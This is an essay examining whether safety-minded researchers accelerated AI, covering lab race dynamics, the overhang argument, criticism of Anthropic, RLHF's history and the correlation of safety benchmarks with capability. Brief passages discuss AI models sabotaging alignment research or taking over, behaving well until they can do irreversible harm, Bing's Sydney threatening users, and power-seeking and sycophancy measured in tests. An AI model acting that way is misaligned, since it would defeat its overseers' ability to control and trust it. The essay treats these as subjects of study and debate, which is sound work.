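The third laboratory's entry also gives all three laboratories a reason to hurry. If hurrying adds 5 percentage points to each laboratory's risk, the benefit disappears. If it adds 10 points, the overall risk rises to 35%, even though the third laboratory is still the most careful.

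A fourth laboratory, as careful as the third, would help less. If its entry caused no extra hurry, it would lower the risk from 25% to 22.5%, so an additional 2.5 points of risk from hurry would cancel the benefit. The argument therefore gets weaker each time someone acts on it, because each newcomer competes partly with other careful developers.

The careful people who found the third laboratory may come from one of the original two. If their departure raises that laboratory's risk from 30% to 40%, the third laboratory lowers the overall risk only to 28.3%. OpenAI may have become riskier in this way when Anthropic's founders left, though nobody knows how much influence they would have kept by staying.

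These numbers are invented, and the real effect of competition might be smaller or much larger. In Gan's race model, where all the laboratories take the same care, adding a third laboratory raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. To offset an effect that large, a newcomer would have to be far more careful than its rivals or make them more careful. Astral Codex Ten was broadly sympathetic to the laboratories but could not explain the reasoning of OpenAI's founders, because OpenAI had probably started a race and could hardly claim to be preventing one.

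### Would someone else have built it?

Altman's email conflates two claims, that humanity will eventually build powerful AI and that somebody worse will build it soon if better people don't. The case for careful developers to lead depends on the second. Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook reaching it in 2044 and preferred OpenAI, but acknowledged making up the dates. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, it wrote, the extra thirty years might produce safety methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

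In 2026 there is strong evidence that someone else would soon build whatever one developer refused to build. Several American companies are within months of one another in capability, and Chinese developers are not far behind. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would keep building frontier systems and would probably hire much of its staff.

The evidence that others would build AGI anyway was much weaker in 2015. Few people with money took AGI seriously, DeepMind was working on games, and most of the companies that now build general language models began only after OpenAI showed that such models worked. Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI forever, but he had little basis for thinking it would arrive at about the same time without him.

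Governments have sometimes held a technology back. Astral Codex Ten cites the European Union's restrictions on genetically modified crops and American regulation of nuclear power as rules that effectively stopped an industry. Frontier AI should also be easier to control than most software, because it needs chips and data centres that only a few organisations can afford. But voluntary appeals have failed. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the 2023 pause letter, which Musk signed, had no effect on the industry's pace.

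The belief that nobody can stop AI also tends to be self-fulfilling. People who hold it start companies instead of campaigning for limits, and each new company makes limits harder to achieve. By 2026 AI was much harder to stop than it had been in 2015, partly because of the people who had assumed it couldn't be stopped.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top." A company at the frontier shows that it can build AI responsibly and still sell it, and rivals then have to match its standards to keep their customers, staff and regulators happy. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October 2026 that this was how "we can raise the bar for the entire industry", and that it works only if the company is at the frontier.

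Anthropic's rivals have sometimes followed its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies for dangerous capabilities after Anthropic published its own in 2023. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, Altman and Musk endorsed his plan, as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports. Endorsing a plan is easy, however, and the published policies matter only if companies keep to them.

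Rivals can also follow a leader in lowering safety standards. When the company best known for caution loosens a limit, others can more easily defend having no such limit. In a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira made a broader version of this point, arguing that if people as worried as Anthropic's staff are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." He objected that their participation reassures everyone else, though he did not doubt their sincerity.

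In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 account of its strategy, *Core views on AI safety*, software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. He also objected that it had not discussed the incentives that would push its founders, funders and employees to go faster. The race to the top partly explains how Anthropic could influence other laboratories, since customers and regulators can put pressure on them, but it does not address the incentives within Anthropic.

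Being at the frontier may have given Anthropic more influence over governments than over rivals. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He thinks the evidence became undeniable in the months before he wrote, and gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, as the clearest example. He then called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models.

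If this account is right, Anthropic's careful example persuaded few governments, but several people who had ignored the warnings changed their minds after the company demonstrated a dangerous capability. That demonstration required someone to train such a model, and it might have been better for a developer that planned to restrict the model to do so first. However, rivals also learned from the model what was possible.

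### How much did safety-minded people speed things up?

*What just happened?* argues that people worried about AI caused much of the acceleration they feared. Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models, partly because he thought safety research needed stronger ones, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips. Irving, another safety researcher, brought the same conviction to DeepMind. The scaling laws paper alerted many academic researchers to the possibility of AGI.

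The writer's best example is ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field. The writer doesn't remember how the team justified the launch, but expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. At the time, the most likely candidates were DeepMind, which had Sparrow, and Anthropic, which was holding back its first Claude. Safety-minded people had a large part in all three projects. Each group could argue that holding back would achieve nothing because the others would go ahead, although an agreement among a few dozen people who mostly knew one another might have delayed both the release and the investment that followed.

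Such a delay might not have lasted long. In 2017, Google researchers with no safety mission had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the price of computation kept falling. Sutskever and Alec Radford, rather than OpenAI's safety researchers, did most of the work on the first GPT model. Once language models could write fluent text and working code, companies had a strong commercial reason to improve them.

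Some defenders of the laboratories accept that safety-minded people sped up AI before 2022, but think that one more of them makes little difference now that the whole industry believes in AGI. When few researchers believed in it, a handful who did could change the direction of the field. Critics reply that most researchers still work on whatever is popular, and that the people who work out what to build next are those who think hard about what advanced AI will look like. Anthropic fits the critics' view, since it started far behind and reached the frontier within five years.

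Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety-minded developers have sped up AI overall. DeepMind's turn to language models depended on someone who came from OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent evidence that the field was heading there anyway. Safety-minded people probably brought today's models forward by a year or more, though AI would probably have advanced past its 2018 level without them. For people who think safety research needs time, a year is a serious loss.

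The premise about speed also conflicts with the premise about influence. A developer with enough influence to change how its rivals build AI can usually also change how fast they build it. Anthropic could claim to add little speed in 2021, when it had no product and almost no influence, but it can't easily claim that now. Its defenders have a better case if they concede that it speeds up AI and argue that the good its influence does outweighs the harm.

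### The overhang argument

Some people in the field went further and argued that building AI sooner could make it safer. Their argument rests on the idea of an overhang, which is unused capacity for fast progress, such as idle chips, that developers could later use up suddenly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the idea in 2008 as a background risk. It was later used to argue for speed, on the grounds that if developers use up the capacity now, while their systems are weak, progress should be slower when the systems are strong enough to be dangerous.

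*What just happened?* quotes Paul Christiano, who did safety research at OpenAI, making this case. He thought it would be much better for the training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A developer that already spends $10 billion has less room to multiply its budget quickly, so an unexpected breakthrough would lead to a smaller jump.

Whether this works depends on how much AI developers' demand affects the supply of chips. Suppose developers now use one unit of chips. They can build now, using every new chip as it arrives, or they can keep using one unit until year 4 and then use everything available. In one version, the supply of chips doubles each year whatever AI developers do. In the other, it triples each year if developers are buying and grows by only 20% a year if they are not.

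| | Chips in use in year 3 | Chips in use in year 4 | Growth in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply doubles regardless, build now | 8 | 16 | 2 times |
| Supply doubles regardless, wait | 1 | 16 | 16 times |
| Supply follows demand, build now | 27 | 81 | 3 times |
| Supply follows demand, wait | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 times |

If chip supply doubles regardless of demand, building now makes progress in year 4 much slower than waiting would. Developers still reach 16 units at the same time, but they get there in steps, with several years to study weaker systems. If supply follows demand, building now makes progress in year 4 faster and leaves developers with almost 40 times as many chips as waiting would.

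The real chip market has features of both. Factories take years to build, and other industries also buy chips, so some of the supply would have come anyway. But data centre owners have greatly increased their spending because of AI. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a chip supply that doesn't respond to demand.

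Chips are also only one source of unused room for progress. A better algorithm, like Magic's, lets developers do more with the chips they have. *What just happened?* describes safety-minded people defending the speeding up of algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress. The argument is even weaker if AI systems can soon improve themselves on existing chips, because every earlier improvement then brings self-improvement closer.

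Altman used the argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity to make chips. That would increase the supply of chips in the years when, by his earlier reasoning, a large supply would be most dangerous.

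*What just happened?*, whose writer had heard Altman make the argument in person, concluded from the chip plans that he had been lying about his motives. That goes further than the evidence. Altman may have changed his mind, believed the argument without caring much about it, or thought that new factories would open too late to matter. But he argued for speed when chips seemed scarce and then for more chips, so concern about the overhang cannot have been guiding his decisions.

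### Costly decisions

The case for a careful leader depends on how it behaves when caution hurts its business. In an October 2026 post, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's work on a federal AI bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer, and conceded that it could have handled some of the criticism better.

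Anthropic probably gave up the most by delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models. It first had them in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them in sales pitches. The company also turned away firms under Chinese control and supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

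Holding back Mythos is good evidence of care, because Anthropic gave up revenue and allowed close rivals time to catch up. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop building something dangerous. The company delayed the release but not the training, and nothing prevented it from using the models in its own research in the meantime. If Anthropic had a lead of several months, as Amodei's defence implies, nobody else would have had a model like Mythos during that time, and Anthropic was advancing the frontier rather than keeping up with it.

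Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company reasoned that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections might set the pace. This turns the argument for careful leadership into a reason not to stop. A developer can always find a less careful rival, so one that accepts this reasoning without limit will never conclude that care requires it to stop. The argument needs some point at which the developer stops even if less careful rivals continue.

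Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks the company is already caught in this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and pointed out that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible developer. Both could be right, because the most responsible company in a reckless industry may still be taking risks that nobody should take.

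### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, four weeks after Amodei's defence, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The National quotes it as calling on readers to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." More than 1,000 people signed, according to the organisers' own count in *AISN #86*.

The signers made three main charges:

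- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could concentrate power and escape human control, but races to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety commitments.
- It lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests.

Anthropic's prospectus largely supports the charge about self-improvement, since it describes the practice as both a competitive strength and a danger. The charge about commitments rests mainly on the February change to Anthropic's scaling policy, which Exame calls the centre of the accusation. Anthropic did make that change, but Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that it was a U-turn, and the new policy added regular public risk reports.

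The record on regulation is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic resisted three bills, including SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. Amodei says in his June essay that the company helped pass RAISE. These accounts may not contradict each other, because a company can lobby to weaken a bill and later support what is left of it. The organisers think Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

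Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, strengthened that suspicion. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before Congress. The draft required more transparency, but had weaker enforcement and would have overridden more state law. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the part about state law.

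A developer can have an innocent reason to want weaker enforcement. Charlie Bullock, who thought the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than it should be, noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers to shut down models. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the White House at the time, so its fear was plausible. But the fear also concerned Anthropic's own position, which is what the critics were complaining about.

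The list of signers doesn't help much in judging the charges. Some, such as Max Tegmark, want AI to slow down, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want it to go faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. The researcher Nathan Lambert, a critic of Anthropic, declined to sign because he found the text too strong. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared for their funding or their relationships. His centre claims that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of AI safety work. If this is even roughly right, the company faces less criticism from experts than it otherwise would, and one of the checks on its carefulness is weak.

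A defender could accept every charge and still want Anthropic to lead, because the argument depends on how the company compares with its rivals. The signers did not make that comparison. They rejected Anthropic's claim to be safe but named no frontier developer they would trust more, and many of them think none deserves trust.

### Rivalry with China

American developers often add that if they slow down, China will win. The idea is older than the present race. *What just happened?* suggests that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China when he scaled up GPT-3. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten called China the biggest problem for any plan to slow AI through regulation, because American rules do not apply there. The third made-up date on its list was 2048, when China would reach superintelligence. Amodei still held this view in September 2026, even while calling for a slowdown. He told CNN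 that if democracies go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology."

The argument is strongest for people who mainly fear what governments might do with AI they control. An authoritarian state could use AI for surveillance, or to direct weapons without relying on soldiers who might disobey. If this is the main danger, who is ahead matters a great deal, and keeping a lead could be worth some risk of an accident.

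The argument that careful developers should lead is much weaker for people who mainly fear losing control of AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Exame that if he is right about superintelligence, there will be no survivors, whichever company builds it first. Care would still matter if only some developers could control such a system, but a developer that doesn't know how to control one gains nothing by beating China to it.

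A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models and four months after it released them to the public. This suggests that an American developer at the frontier might have time to delay by several months, but not by several years. The argument therefore doesn't justify refusing short delays.

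Racing may also shorten the lead it is meant to protect. DeepSeek, for example, followed a path that American companies had already shown to work. Restricting the sale of advanced chips, which Anthropic supports, slows China without requiring American developers to go faster. People who worry about China can therefore support a policy that compromises safety less than racing does. However, the restrictions also give Chinese leaders a reason to distrust American proposals to cooperate.

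The alternative is an agreement with China. Soares wants the two governments to supervise the most advanced chips together, so no company or country can go ahead alone. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," as Futurism reports. Astral Codex Ten's author told people who work on AI policy that an agreement sounded very hard. They asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

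## Safety research that makes models more capable

Developers who worry about safety say they need to be at the frontier partly to do safety research there. Some of that research has also made AI more capable and more profitable. The best-known example is RLHF. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it as a first step toward controlling much stronger systems, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

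Safety researchers often justify such work by appealing to differential progress, which means advancing safety more than capability. Suppose a lab needs 60 units of capability research to reach a dangerous level, and does 10 units a month along with 1 unit of safety research. It reaches that level in six months, with 6 units of safety research done. Suppose a new technique then doubles the pace of safety research and raises the pace of capability research by half. The lab now gets there in four months, with 8 units done. The technique counts as differential progress because the lab knows more about safety when it reaches the dangerous level. But governments and outside testers, whose work the technique doesn't speed up, have two fewer months to prepare.

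*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is easier to separate improvements in speed from improvements in security in ordinary computing than to separate capability from safety in AI. A more capable model, for instance, may cause fewer accidents but do more damage when someone misuses it.

### How RLHF works

A model trained only to predict web text often continues a request instead of carrying it out. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote more story assignments. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF trains a model on those preferences.

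Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
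3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model learns to make the gap between two scores predict which answer a person will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean the person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A's score is one point higher, there is a 73% chance that the person prefers A. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The third step also penalises the language model for diverging too far from its starting version, because training on the score alone tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

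OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Its behaviour reflected the preferences of a small group, since the contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### From safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, never expected it to be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it toward the ones they rated highly. He expected this to break down eventually because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model might behave well until it was able to do irreversible harm.

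The proposed remedies were more elaborate. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who then has less to work out alone. But these methods also required a model to learn from slow, expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most researchers Christiano talked to thought that was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that it could be done, so that others would take an interest in the more elaborate methods.

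The first RLHF experiments, in 2017, trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Christiano considered using artificial feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Christiano also tried the method on a language model that year with Alec Radford, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, built a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019.

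Weak language models were holding this work back, so safety researchers had a reason to want stronger ones. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Irving recalled that his team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger." This reasoning was part of the case for GPT-2 and GPT-3, though Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company.

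Irving left for DeepMind, where he led Sparrow. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that became InstructGPT. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory.

Another project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who mainly worked on reinforcement learning, justified it on safety grounds. As Ngo remembers it, his argument was roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join. In a reply to Ngo's post, a colleague on the reinforcement learning team said he had told everyone involved at the time that the argument was poor.

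As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the period described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web." Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Analysts at the bank UBS called this the fastest growth they had seen in 20 years of following the internet.

### A small model that people preferred

InstructGPT had already shown how much RLHF could improve a product. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

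The final round of training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. Even an executive with no interest in safety could have invested in alignment for commercial reasons.

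RLHF mostly taught the small model to use what it already knew in the way people wanted, and did not make it more knowledgeable than the large one. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Researchers who use "capability" to mean what a model could do with ideal prompting can therefore say that RLHF added little, but it added a great deal to what customers and investors care about, which is what they can actually get from a model.

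This version of RLHF made InstructGPT much more obedient, but the benefits for safety were uneven. When the model was supposed to rely only on text the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but no less without that request, and far more when asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

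### Anthropic builds something to align

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, proposed a helpful, honest and harmless general assistant as a "laboratory for alignment." According to the passage that *What just happened?* quotes, most alignment research until then had used specialised systems, studied a small part of the problem or been speculative. Researchers had an excuse for this when there was no highly capable general AI to study, but large language models had removed that excuse.

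Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. In a later paper, Anthropic trained such an assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

Anthropic was right that nobody can study how an assistant misbehaves without having one. But a lab can give the same reason for building the next, stronger assistant, which will also fail in new ways. Without a limit on how strong a model the research requires, the argument will justify any amount of scaling.

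Whether the detour was worthwhile also depends on what followed. Ngo says the more principled oversight methods that were supposed to come after RLHF mostly never arrived. Anthropic instead handed more of the judging to AI, starting with Constitutional AI, in which a model rather than a person supplies the feedback. Christiano conceded part of this in 2023, saying he had expected methods like debate to start working with models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He thought the most compelling argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked better at small scale.

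### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Christiano still defended the work. He thought it had made research on harder problems more credible, since few people will listen to a warning that RLHF will fail if nobody has tried it. He also thought it had taught safety researchers how to turn a theory into a working system. He considered it unwise to deliberately leave AI less useful in order to slow it down, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would resist new ones. He also gave a version of the overhang argument.

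The downside, he guessed, was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the post that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He added that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

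Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to try, it was designed for conversation, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that someone was going to make the public notice soon anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out.

They disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate for the extra investment was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI labs, were now racing each other.

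Another critic argued that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much good either. Christiano replied in the same discussion that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is a fair answer, but anyone who counts the earlier arrival of safety research as a benefit also has to count the earlier arrival of ChatGPT as a harm. Christiano accepted that the two had to be weighed against each other.

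### What the record can settle

Safety-minded researchers developed RLHF for language models. They gave safety reasons for it before it had any commercial value, so they probably didn't invent those reasons later to excuse a product.

It is harder to say how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Ngo cites the result with the 1.3-billion-parameter model as evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked almost as well, but he mistakenly describes the larger model as one that OpenAI had already trained to imitate good answers. It was plain GPT-3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. In a more relevant comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. RLHF therefore helped noticeably, though more or better examples might have narrowed the gap.

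Ngo and Habryka also point to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which threatened and argued with users. They take it as an example of what happens without RLHF. But Sydney is weak evidence either way, because Habryka's account of its training relied on Gwern's guesses, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

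Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, but withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

The larger disagreement is about scaling. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models, rather than RLHF. That seems right, since RLHF could make GPT-3 much more useful only because GPT-3 already existed, and safety-minded people had helped build GPT-3 too.

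### Pessimization

Ngo calls the general pattern pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he criticizes how researchers justify their projects. A researcher who justifies a project by its effect on the distant future can choose among many possible futures, and will tend to pick the ones in which the project she already wants to do looks useful. He compares her to an investor who believes the market is a bubble and promises to sell just before it bursts.

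In the discussion below the post, several readers questioned what Ngo was comparing the results with. If everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field, models as strong as today's would probably have arrived later and with less safety research behind them. By that comparison, safety researchers advanced their goal. Other readers compared the results with what the researchers could easily have done instead, such as staying out of capability work and refusing to join AGI labs, and by that standard they did much worse. Ngo's evidence mostly supports this second criticism, although the word "pessimization" suggests the first comparison.

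Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, gave the fullest defence. He agreed with much of the history, but many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults, so he thinks almost any progress on alignment will help to sell AI. Showing that a method helped to sell AI is therefore not enough to condemn it. Critics also have to count the benefits, and Marks thinks current models could have been much worse. For example, they mostly don't cause the havoc they are capable of, and they reason in language that people can read.

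A reply to Marks drew on the researcher Wei Dai's distinction between legible problems, which companies and governments can easily see, and illegible ones, which they can't. A company has to fix legible problems before it can sell its product, so safety researchers who fix them early may save the company some time but add little safety. Nobody else is likely to work on the illegible problems. This is a good reason for safety researchers to be wary of projects with obvious commercial value, though the reason is weaker where a company would fix a problem only well enough to sell the product.

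### Do safety tests measure safety?

Safety and capability are hard to separate in argument, but researchers can try to measure the difference. In 2024, Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, did this with 26 chat models. They first gave each model a single capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

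They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests that researchers use to measure safety. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping first with second and fourth with fifth in one ranking would give a correlation of 80%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

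| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
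| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could therefore improve its results on several "safety" tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents general progress of this kind as progress on safety. The two negative figures are more worrying, because the more capable models tended to behave worse on those tests. Both tests measure what a model tends to do, while ETHICS measures whether it can identify the right answer, which a model can do without acting on it.

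The study compared different models, so it doesn't show whether a particular safety technique makes a given model more capable. A test that mostly tracks capability across the industry can still detect a real improvement within one model. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT from the same base as GPT-3, but InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test is good.

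The figures are also old. The sample included models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so the correlations may have changed. Tests of whether a model deceives people or resists oversight have since become more important, and developers could report the same calculation for each test, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

### Using AI to do the safety research

Labs now want AI to do much of the alignment research. According to Ngo, Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year, and he suspects Jan Leike, who had long advocated it, played a large part.

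Marks describes the plan as a chain. Each generation of AI must not take over, and it must help people make the next generation meet the same two conditions. To help, it has to be good enough at the research and must not sabotage it. If every generation meets these conditions, people only have to make each model safe enough to help with the next, rather than solve the safety problem for an extremely powerful system all at once. Supporters add that if AI will end up doing most alignment research, making it more capable has a large benefit to weigh against the danger.

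Ngo's main objection is that a model trained to do alignment research will also be good at capability research. Both involve planning experiments, writing training code and explaining unexpected results. He writes that if labs had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

He also thinks a lab would get little warning that the plan was failing. Nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to being able to take over, so a lab could believe each generation had passed until one took over. Marks's conditions are still useful because they show what a lab would have to demonstrate. The absence of sabotage is probably the hardest condition to demonstrate.

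If AI triples the pace of both kinds of research, the lab in the earlier example reaches the dangerous level in two months instead of six, still with 6 units of safety research. If AI triples the pace of capability research but only doubles that of safety research, the lab gets there with 4 units. The second case is plausible. Marks himself thinks that AI speeds up work with checkable answers more than work that needs judgment, as much safety research does. To get back to 6 units, the lab would have to put 50% more effort into safety. Anthropic could probably do that, since safety work received only about 6% of its AI research compute in the week it sampled.

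To judge whether his research mainly helps Anthropic to win, Marks asks whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have the results. He says he now publishes less than he used to. Some of the work is too routine to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who don't want to help competitors. When a lab keeps safety research secret to avoid helping competitors, it gets the commercial benefit, but the research doesn't make other labs' models safer. One of Marks's favourite proposals is to require labs to spend substantial compute on research that they make public.

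## Why individual researchers join and stay

A company can act on its arguments for building frontier models only if skilled people agree to work there. Many of these people could work elsewhere, and some think the technology might kill everyone. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, posted while still there that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

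Many researchers share the worry. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

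That survey covered the whole field rather than frontier labs. In the summer of 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI safety researcher, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab staff. Some staff who didn't sign may have agreed but not wanted to object in public, so her figure is a poor guide to how many would accept a pause.

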